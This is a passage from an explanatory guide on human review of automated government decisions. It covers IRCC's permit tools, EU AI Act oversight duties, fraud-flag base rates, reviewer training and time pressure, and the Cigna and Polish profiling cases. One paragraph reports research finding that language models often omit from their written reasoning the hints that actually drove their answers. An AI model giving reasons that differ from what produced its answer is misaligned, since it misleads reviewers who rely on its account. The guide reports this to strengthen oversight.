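- *A new model version.* It may make different mistakes from the ones that reviewers have learned to look for.
- *A new use of the score*, such as using a reading order as a shortlist.
- *Fewer reviewers, or more cases for each of them.*
- *New permissions for an agent*, including access to another database.
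- *A change in the rules or in who applies.* IRCC developed its tool for study permit extensions without data from before 2024, because the student programme had just changed, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025).
- *Bad results*, such as a run of successful appeals or a seeded case that nobody caught.

Some of these changes need a numerical threshold. For example, "more cases" could mean 20% more per reviewer than on the day of signing. If the office controls the change, the old setting should stay in place until someone signs for the new one. If it doesn't, as when half the reviewers resign, the record should state in advance whether the system slows down or stops.

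The choice also needs an expiry date, because the events on the list may never happen to an old system. Canada's electronic travel authorisation, one of IRCC's most automated tools, didn't require an impact assessment because it predated the requirement.

### From grade to signature at Canada's immigration department

IRCC built two tools for people in Canada who want to extend a work permit or get one after graduating. The tools pick out routine applications and can approve the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters such as crime and security, and makes the final decision. Officers handle the more complex applications in the usual way.

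IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the tools 52 points and puts them in Level II. IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but that the effects on people's rights, health and finances would be little or none because the tools can only approve. A tool for prioritising claims scored 30 and was put in Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

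This is mostly reasonable, but the tools also sort the remaining applications by complexity, and officers see the result in a spreadsheet. An officer may well be more suspicious of a file that wasn't approved automatically. IRCC trains officers not to let the sorting influence them and explains in their manual that it doesn't indicate risk. IRCC's later tool for study permits has a better safeguard, because officers receive no information about the system's analysis, according to Immigration News Canada.

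IRCC considered processes without automation and analysed the strengths and weaknesses of a tool for graduates' permits. It preferred automation because it would speed up processing and make better use of staff. Its explanation for this preference doesn't mention accuracy, so a reader can't tell from it whether officers or the tools judge eligibility better.

IRCC chose to automate the approval of eligibility and have an officer make the final decision. Officers must review all the relevant information in a file, but if they reassessed eligibility every time, the tools would save little work. The tools therefore probably decide eligibility in routine cases. This choice is defensible because a wrong approval rarely harms the applicant and IRCC checks whether officers reach the same positive conclusions as the tools, but stating the choice openly would be clearer.

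*Signature.* The published form lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC", with the job title "N/A". It also records that a Level II system needed no approval to operate. The 2024 proposal would have an assistant deputy minister approve such a system, and the current questionnaire asks for that person's name. OMB requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, after a reviewer from the same agency who wasn't involved in development has commented.

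A complete record for IRCC's tools could fit on one page. In this example, the figures for checking, reopening and expiry are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a work permit applicant is eligible |
| Grade | Level II, 52 points |
| The tools may | Approve eligibility in routine cases, but never refuse or recommend refusal |
| Officers must | Check admissibility, assess eligibility in all other cases, and make every final decision |
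| Rejected options | Officers assess all eligibility (too slow); the tools issue permits (nobody would check admissibility) |
| Check | Each month, officers reassess 200 automatic approvals without seeing the tools' answer |
| Reopens if | Officers disagree with more than 2% of those approvals, the eligibility rules change, or a tool gets a new function |
| Expires | 12 months after signature |
| Accepted by | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, by name |

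Before signing off on automation, the assistant deputy minister should ask how often two officers disagree about the same application. If they disagree on 6% of routine cases, a 2% limit on disagreement between the tools and officers would reopen the decision to automate even if the tools were as good as an officer.

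## Teaching reviewers what the system can and cannot do

Since 2010, courts in Spain's Basque Country have used a tool called EPV-R to estimate how likely someone is to commit severe violence against a partner. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS's guidance on human oversight, cites reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, were unsure how to use them, and sometimes followed them uncritically. Judges have full authority to disagree with a score, but that authority is of little use if they don't know what the score means.

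### What the rules require reviewers to understand

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act addresses the provider, which must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first three concern understanding. In the European Commission's consolidated text, reviewers must be able to:

- (a) "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
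- (b) "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people to decide on;
- (c) "correctly interpret" the output, for example with the interpretation tools available.

Point (b) is the easiest to satisfy and probably does the least good. A warning about over-reliance didn't prevent it in the knee study.

Points (a) and (c) are more demanding because they depend on facts about the specific system. Most of these facts should come from the provider's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people and the input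 data it needs.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lists competence and training separately. An experienced benefits officer may know the housing rules but have no training in the software, and a data analyst who understands the software may not know which kinds of income count. The article doesn't specify how much training is necessary or require a test.

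These duties apply only from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's duty on *AI literacy*, in Article 4, has applied since February 2025 and covers every AI system, but it is now much weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

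An office could therefore meet Article 4 today with a general course on AI, and its reviewers might still have no idea how often their own system is wrong. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 requires neither standardised training nor certificates. It still recommends good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The think tank interface points out that the softer wording doesn't change deployers' duty to train the staff who operate high-risk systems.

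US federal agencies have a stricter rule. For high-impact AI, OMB requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. This is the only one of these rules that expressly requires anyone to assess the operators. The nearest EU equivalent is a recommendation in AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, that organisations follow training with an evaluation of whether people have absorbed it.

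### Manuals that only engineers can read

Article 14(3) allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider can design a screen that shows the payslips beside each fraud warning, but only the office can teach its staff to read them. Deployers often overlook their part. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about Article 26.

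The provider's instructions must be "comprehensible to deployers", but a deployer's reviewers may not understand them. Suppose the manual for a fraud-detection system gives its performance as "recall 0.90, false positive rate 0.05, threshold 0.70". The office has a data analyst who understands this, so the provider can argue that it has done its duty, although none of the officers who review claims could use the information. Article 26(2) makes the office responsible for the officers' competence even if the manual is poor, so someone in the office has to explain the figures in terms the officers can use.

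The European Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough, in its 2025 answers on AI literacy, written before the amendment. AESIA suggests that the system itself adapt its language to each kind of user. In its example, software proposes amounts of aid for families. The officials who grant the aid see in plain language how accurate the software's predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar results. Technicians see the same information in technical form.

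Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, and the employer who buys the software may then struggle to oversee it.

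An office without access to a system's code, model or data can still run its own test. OMB tells agencies in this position to use other methods, such as querying the system and observing its outputs. A benefits office could take 300 closed claims whose correct outcomes are already established, run them through the software, and count the errors. This would also measure how well the software works on the office's own claimants.

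There is no official guidance yet on how much understanding is enough under the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance duties is due to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

### Why most of the fraud flags are wrong

Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the honest ones.

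| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The provider can truthfully say that its software catches 90% of fraud, passes 95% of honest claims, and is right about 95% of claims overall. Yet only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of honest claims that the software wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of fraudulent claims that it catches. A reviewer who has heard the provider's figures will naturally assume that a flagged claimant is probably a fraudster.

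Overall accuracy is a particularly misleading measure here. Software that never flagged anybody would classify 98% of the claims correctly, more than the real system does, but it would catch no fraud.

The flags are still useful for choosing which claims an officer should check, because a flagged claim has a 27% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2% for a claim picked at random. But a 27% chance of fraud is a poor reason to stop someone's housing support.

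The 27% also depends on how common fraud is. If the provider tested the software on claims of which 10% were fraudulent, 67% of its flags were right, assuming the same error rates. In an office where 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, about 8% of flags would be right. An office therefore has to calculate this figure from its own claims instead of copying it from the provider's brochure.

### What else to ask about the system

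*Purpose and excluded uses.* The office bought this software to choose which claims an officer should check. Nobody has tested its flags for refusing claims or setting penalties, so the office shouldn't use them for either. Reviewers need to know the excluded uses as well as the purpose, because they may be the first to notice when a colleague starts treating a flag as a finding.

*Errors by type.* The EDPS suggests telling reviewers which type of error to watch for most closely, based on the harm each type does. In breast cancer screening, that is a missed cancer. In bank fraud detection, it is a false alarm, which blocks a legitimate customer's payment. A benefits office would probably worry most about false alarms too, because one can leave an honest family without money for rent.

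*Errors by group.* An average can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 1,800 of the 9,800 honest claimants have irregular wages and the software wrongly flags 270 of them, or 15%. It wrongly flags 220 of the other 8,000, or less than 3%. If it also catches 30 fraudsters with irregular wages and 150 with regular wages, then 10% of its flags are correct for claimants with irregular wages and 41% for those with regular wages. An officer who knows only the overall figure of 27% will be too suspicious of flagged claimants with irregular wages.

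*Inputs it handles badly.* IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and the EDPS reports that some were unsafe or incorrect, especially for rare cancers and unusual patients that its training hadn't covered well. Its provider relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. In benefit claims, the difficult inputs might be back pay, two jobs in one month, or an employer that has changed its name. Training should also cover what the software does with a missing payslip, because if it treats the gap as a zero, it may report a discrepancy that doesn't exist.

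*What a score means.* Suppose the software scores each claim from 0 to 100 and flags those with 70 or more. The score only ranks claims by how suspicious they are, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of fraud. If it did, at least 469 of the 670 flagged claims should be fraudulent, but only 180 are.

*Information the system lacks.* The software compares the claimant's form with payroll data, without using her letter explaining her overtime or the note of her phone call in June. This may be the most useful item on the list, since reviewers can use it to decide where to look first.

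### Limits of language models

Many systems now include a language model that summarises the file or explains a recommendation. The summary can be wrong in ways the reviewer won't expect from a database.

A language model writes text that is likely to follow from what it has been given. If a payslip has no date, the model may make up a plausible one, an error known as *hallucination*. The invented date looks like a real one, so the reviewer has to check it against the payslip. According to Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, the Commission says staff need training on hallucination even if they only use generative AI.

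Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says current language models cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty, and lists this as a cause of over-reliance. Models have improved since then, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on "95% certain" unless someone has checked how often her model is right when it gives that figure.

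The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old and newer ones will have different rates, but the problem matters for any reviewer who reads "flagged because of inconsistent income". The income may be inconsistent even though the model flagged the case because of something else, such as the claimant's address. The reviewer should check whether the stated reason is true and whether it would be enough by itself.

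Even a relevant explanation can make people less careful. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites another 2021 study, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

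Answers can also change with the wording of a claim. One claimant writes that she "stopped working in March", and another that her "shifts dried up around March". The facts may be the same, but the model may summarise the first as unemployment and the second as continuing casual work. An office can measure this on its own system by having an officer reword 50 closed claims without changing the facts, then running both versions of each. If the recommendation changes in four of the 50, wording alone can change the recommendation in roughly 8% of cases. The office should also run some identical claims twice, because many models give different answers to the same text.

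### A sheet of limits

An officer reviewing a flagged claim won't consult a 60-page manual, but she may well look at a single page beside her screen. The sheet below is for the fraud software in the example, and all its details are invented.

| Item | What reviewers need to know |
|---|---|
| Use it to | Choose which claims to check first |
| Never use it to | Refuse a claim, stop a payment or conclude that someone lied |
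| If it flags a claim | 27 in 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, and 73 are honest |
| If it doesn't | About 2 in 1,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent |
| Most false alarms | Claimants with irregular wages: only 10 in 100 of their flags are right |
| Handles badly | Back pay, two jobs in one month, renamed employers, missing payslips |
| Score | 70 or more triggers a flag, but 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of fraud |
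| Never sees | Letters, phone notes, the reason for any overtime |
| Written summary | A language model writes it, so check names, dates and amounts against the documents; the reason it gives may not be the real one |
| You may | Clear a flag yourself, or refer any claim to an investigator; only the investigator can stop a payment |
| Valid for | Version 4.2 with the threshold at 70 |

The sheet gives the error rates as counts ("27 in 100") because most people find these easier to understand than terms like "false positive rate". It leaves out how the software works internally because an officer doesn't need to know this to handle a flag. The EDPS wants training to cover the topic in general terms, and a one-hour course can do that.

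The office should write "unknown" on the sheet wherever it has no figure. If nobody has measured the error rate for people with irregular wages, an officer who sees that word will at least know not to assume the rate is low.

### Three questions for a reviewer

Officers may appear to accept the sheet without taking it in, so the office should test them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that such a test must measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. In the fraud example, an officer who cleared every flag without reading anything would be right 73% of the time, and one who upheld every flag would never clear a flagged fraudster. A test that measured only one of the two abilities would give one of these officers a good mark. Officers must also be able to tell which decisions are theirs.

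1. *The software has flagged a claim, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is it to be fraudulent?* About one in four. An officer who answers 90% has confused the share of fraudsters who get flagged with the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. This is an easy mistake to make, and she will probably make it with every file until someone corrects her.

2. *Here are two flagged files. What would you do with each?* In the first, a hotel worker's income doubled in August, and her payslips show that the hotel paid her three months' arrears. In the second, payroll data show a second job, and the claimant has signed a form declaring that he has none, dated a month after he started it. The officer should clear the first flag, because back pay explains the discrepancy. She should refer the second, since he may have an explanation but an investigator needs to hear it. She should mention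 the evidence in each case. "The software is often wrong" would be a bad reason for clearing the first, even though it leads to the right answer.

3. *The software hasn't flagged this claim, but one of the payslips looks altered. What do you do?* She should refer it to an investigator. The software misses 20 of the 200 fraudulent claims, and this may be one of them. If she says that an unflagged claim must be fine, she hasn't understood its limits. If she says she would stop the payment, she has misunderstood her own authority.

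The office should change the files in the second question regularly, as colleagues will share the answers.

### Showing failures instead of warning about them

The EDPS recommends that training include a sample of the system's failures and instructions for responding to the common ones. It notes research showing that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with the help of software that diagnosed faults. All of them had been told that the software could fail, but only some saw it fail during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The experiment was small, and the training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. Still, the result makes sense, because seeing an error helps a reviewer learn what errors look like.

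The best time to teach this is probably when reviewers start. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research shows that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they behave later. If a new officer happens to see only correct outputs in her first weeks, the office may accidentally build the kind of trust that researchers built deliberately in the 2023 mammography experiment.

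Enthusiasm for the software may also be harmful. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or if a correction took extra effort. A provider's launch-day demonstration, in which everything works, therefore prepares reviewers poorly. The effect of extra effort is harder to reduce through training, so the office would do better to make corrections easier.

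In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for underwater mines in sonar images with an automated aid. The experimenter introduced the aid with examples of a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, a harmless image it had passed and a harmless image it had wrongly flagged. A benefits office could introduce its own system the same way in ten minutes, using four old claims.

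Longer practice should use a realistic mix of right and wrong flags. If half the flags in a training set are right, officers will learn to expect that and will be too suspicious of flagged claims when they start work. In the fraud example, about three of 12 flags should be right. The set should also include some unflagged claims, one of them a fraud that the system missed.

AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode for this purpose, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, the software suggests an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the suggestion as wrong and give the correct range. AESIA would allow this mode only in a test environment, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. (Seeded cases, which do go among real files, need safeguards against this.)

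It is unclear how soon the effect of training fades. The EDPS gives no figure, and OMB leaves the interval to each agency. Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, so an office whose system makes few errors may need refreshers more often than one whose system makes many. An office could find its own interval by repeating the test with new files after three months and after six. If reviewers do noticeably worse at three months, yearly training isn't enough.

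Officers should be retrained whenever a new version of the software is introduced, even if no training is scheduled, and AESIA advises paying special attention to training at such times. If the provider fixes the problem with back pay but the new version makes errors with self-employed claimants, officers who still have the old sheet will be looking for the wrong mistakes.

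## Giving reviewers the time, information and authority to disagree

A benefits officer may know that 73 of every 100 claims her software flags are honest. That knowledge is of little use if she has eight minutes for a file that takes 25 to review, or if her manager asks her to justify herself whenever she clears a flag.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

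- *Causal power*: she can really change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

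The EDPS adopts these conditions but interprets the third more broadly, as the freedom to override the system when appropriate, including without fear of the employer's reaction. This broader version is more useful for an office, where reviewers are more likely to fear their managers than to be severely sleep-deprived.

The list is hard to prove wrong as a definition. If a well-equipped radiologist misses a cancer, Sterz and colleagues can always reply that her epistemic access wasn't sufficient. The list is more useful for working out why a review is failing, because each condition needs its own remedy, and giving an officer a stop button doesn't help if they can't tell when to press it.

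### Overriding an output and stopping the system

Of the five abilities that providers must give reviewers under Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, the last two concern the power to intervene. Where appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state".

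Point (d) covers four powers. An officer can decide not to use the fraud software and handle a claim by hand, perhaps because the employer has gone bankrupt and its payroll data are useless. She can disregard a flag by giving it no weight, or override it by changing "refer" to "clear". She can also reverse an output by undoing something that has already happened, such as a suspended payment. Reversal is often the hardest power to build, because the payment may run through another system that the provider doesn't control.

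For point (e), the office has to work out what a safe state is. If every payment waits for the software's clearance, stopping the software leaves thousands of people without money. Letting payments continue without fraud flags would be safer, although the office would pay some fraudulent claims until it restarted the software. AESIA recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the service.

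The office must also decide who may stop the software. If only the head of IT can, an officer who notices at nine o'clock that it has flagged every hotel worker in town has to find him first. If any officer can, somebody will occasionally stop it by mistake. A mistaken stop does little harm here, so it seems best to let any officer pause the flags and require a manager to restart them. A hospital might decide differently about a system that warns of heart failure. (Stop drills can show whether the procedure works in practice.)

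Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-options* for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or reviewer input that the workplace ignores by default. In 2020, the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

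Pseudo-options may also affect how people see their own role. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

In a benefits office, a pseudo-option may be a flag that a reviewer clears but the software restores when it recalculates the next morning, or an override that leaves the claimant's payment frozen until a manager approves it. An office can check for pseudo-options by following ten overrides to the end and seeing whether the claimants got a different outcome.

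### Eight minutes for a 25-minute check

A reviewer can't understand a file she has no time to read. Suppose the fraud software produces 670 flags a week, and three officers each have 30 hours a week to review them. Together they have 90 hours, or about eight minutes per flag. A proper check, which includes reading the payslips and sometimes phoning the employer, takes 25 minutes, so the three officers can properly check 216 flags a week, leaving 454 unreviewed. Checking all 670 would take 279 hours a week, which would require ten officers.

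The office has to arrive at the 25-minute figure by timing careful officers on real files, because the time needed depends on what the officer has to decide. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer.

| Remedy | Proper checks a week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give every flag eight minutes | Few or none | The records show 670 reviews |
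| Hire seven more officers | 670 | Seven salaries |
| Check 216 at random and drop the other flags | 216 | About 122 flagged fraudulent claims go unchecked |
| Raise the threshold until 216 flags remain | 216 | Fraudulent claims with lower scores go unchecked |
| Show the documents beside each flag, cutting a check to 15 minutes | 360 | Only works if officers were losing the time to searching |
| Sort the flags into 300 that take five minutes and 370 that take 25 | 670, with six officers | Somebody has to sort them correctly |

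The first remedy costs nothing, but it is the worst because it hides the shortage from everyone who might fix it. Raising the threshold is probably the best immediate step, because officers would then spend their time on the most suspicious claims. Better screens and sorting can come later.

Dropping a flag is acceptable only if an unreviewed flag has no effect on the claimant. If payments wait until an officer clears the flag, 454 people are left waiting in a typical week, about 332 of them honest, and another 454 join the queue the week after.

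Software can help select which cases people review. Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, in which a system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability, such as 95%. If the set has several answers, a person chooses among them, and in some tasks people were more accurate when they chose from such a set. If it has only one, the decision is solely automated, so some wrong answers will go through without anybody seeing them. An office could reasonably use this method to grant claims, but it would be a bad way to refuse them.

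The American health insurer Cigna provides a well-known example of review without enough time. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system Cigna used to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments it would cover for them. Company doctors signed off the resulting denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They may have reviewed some claims carefully, but the average is too low for them to have done so often.

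Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead.

Checking every AI decision can be dispiriting. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for errors the AI was prone to, concentrated on borderline grades, or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

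The first two approaches would suit the fraud office, where officers could start with claimants who have irregular wages, because they get most of the false alarms. The third leaves the hardest cases to the machine. Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the task, so their workshops don't show which approach catches the most errors. If each outcome is a high-impact decision, each person is entitled to a review of her own case, so selection can only determine the order of the reviews.

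### Explanations that make checking easier

Article 14(4) requires that reviewers be able to interpret a system's output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention the input. An officer may understand the output "income mismatch" without realising that the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name, so she needs to see the records the software compared.

Many providers offer an explanation of the output instead, which can lead reviewers to make worse decisions. In the 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. The explanations may have made the recommendations seem reasonable without giving the clinicians a way to test them.

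Later work is more favourable to explanations. The EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people value explanations most when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple, and something such as money is at stake. The study suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias.

Simple explanations did harm in one study and seem to help in the other. The difference is probably whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. Here are two explanations of the same flag on the hotel worker's claim:

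- "Flagged because of inconsistent income."
- "Declared for August: €1,100. Payroll record: €2,200. See payslip, page 3."

Both are simple, but the first only gives the officer a reason to agree, while the second leads her to page 3, where she finds the word "arrears".

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, the software wouldn't have flagged the claim if August's income had been below €1,500. The officer then knows which fact to check first. For high-stakes decisions, many scholars would go further and use systems that people can follow from start to finish, such as a short set of rules. Neither approach reliably shows when a case is too unusual for the system. The EDPS therefore wants systems to detect some of these cases, such as those with conflicting income records, and pass them to a person.

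When explanations aren't helping reviewers, their notes tend to repeat the system's wording. If an officer writes "inconsistent income" on every referral and can't name the document that convinced her, she probably hasn't checked anything.

### Who judges first, and whether a second person should

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may anchor on it. The office can instead have her record her own view before the software shows its answer. Research cited by Sterz and colleagues suggests that having people think through a case themselves partly counters anchoring, although those people like the system less. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to decide first when the task isn't urgent.

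This takes longer, and a reviewer who has committed to a view may reject the system's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. It is also hard to do with fraud flags, because an officer who sees a claim in her queue knows that the software suspects it.

The office could mix in unflagged claims, say 36 of the 216 weekly reviews, so that officers couldn't be certain whether any one file had been flagged. But they would soon learn that five in six were, and they would find a missed fraud in the 36 extra files only about once in 13 weeks. Hiding only the reason for the flag would be less work. The officer would read the payslips, write down whether the income matches the claim, and only then open the software's explanation.

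The software should save the reviewer's first view so that she can't edit it afterwards. If nearly all her first views read "unclear", or she almost always changes her mind to match the software, the step isn't working.

A second reviewer is another way to get an independent judgement. The EDPS distinguishes two arrangements. In *sequential* review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. This suits administrative work where there is time to reflect. In *parallel* review, two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a third reader.

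The fraud office's three officers could review only 108 flags a week in parallel. They could review about 170 in sequence if a second officer read only the claims that the first wanted to refer to an investigator, assuming that this was 27% of them. The second reading would protect honest claimants from a wrong referral, but it wouldn't catch a fraud that the first officer had cleared. Sequential review is sensible for this office because it worries most about false alarms. In child protection, where both kinds of error can be terrible, parallel review may well be worth the money.

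Two reviewers who both start with the software's explanation may make the same mistake, so each should read the documents first. In sequential review, a second reader who never disagrees, or who signs within seconds, provides no additional check on the decision.

### Why Polish advisers rarely said no

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, that determined what help they could apply for. The system used 24 pieces of information about each person, some from an interview. An adviser would ask, for example, about the main obstacle to returning to work and match the reply to one of 22 set answers.

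*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile faced the most serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

Advisers had the final say on the profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change, so the low override rate is weak evidence that the system was good.

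Advisers rarely overrode the system, mostly because they lacked time, but also because they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they too feared scrutiny from above.

Government policy was ambiguous. The labour ministry presented the score as advice but also wanted local offices to standardise their decisions, and advisers who used their discretion made those decisions less uniform. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected circumstances like these. The advisers had the power to intervene that Article 14(4)(d) would now require, but little freedom to use it.

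*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. HIIG reports that some advisers adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. An adviser choosing among 22 set answers could presumably influence the score without overriding it.

The override rate therefore understates how often advisers disagreed. Workarounds may have helped some people, but they hid the disagreement from the ministry, which could have used it to find faults in the scoring. They also depended on the adviser. In many places the computer in effect made the decision, while in others advisers treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment.

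The system ended for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the system used, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

An office that wants its reviewers to be freer than this can do several things:

- *Write down when to override.* Guidance such as "clear the flag if back pay explains the difference" gives a nervous officer something to point to. It can't cover every case, so it should also say that she may override for reasons not on the list.
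- *Protect reasoned overrides.* The EDPS notes that people hold back because the system may turn out to have been right. The office can promise not to discipline anyone for an override that she supported with evidence at the time, even if it proves mistaken. This doesn't protect an officer who cleared a flag without opening the file.
- *Stop local managers from forbidding overrides.* A manager who thinks officers override too often can ask for a review of the cases.

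When reviewers are not free to disagree, override rates often differ between offices. If two job centres have similar clients and one overrides 8% of profiles while the other overrides none, somebody should talk privately to the staff at the second.

### Targets that reward agreement

A reviewer who has the power, knowledge and freedom to correct an error may still have good reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who is supposed to both correct unfairness in a hiring system and invite only the best candidates. Her duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. They note that the AI Act contains little about intentions because it regulates what people do.

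Employers influence those intentions, often without meaning to. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, some professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Safahi (2026), in *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, recalls similar pressure in the payments industry, where managers measured reviewers on how fast they cleared the queue. Every transaction they held brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for a correct hold. This is one man's recollection, but the incentives he describes would affect most people.

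Paperwork can have the same effect as a target. Suppose a fraud officer has 72 flags a week, of which about 53 are false alarms. Clearing a flag requires a ten-minute report, while referring it takes one click. If she clears all the false alarms, the reports take nearly nine of her 30 hours. She can avoid that work by referring everyone.

Sterz and colleagues worry that people who must file a report only when they override an output may let a wrong one stand. Abolishing the reports would go too far, because having to explain a decision can make people more attentive. The office could instead require the same two-line note whether reviewers accept or override the output, naming the document that settled the matter.

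A target for overrides would be no better. An officer who must reject 20% of outputs will reject 20%, whether or not the outputs are wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may even override outputs to feel needed.

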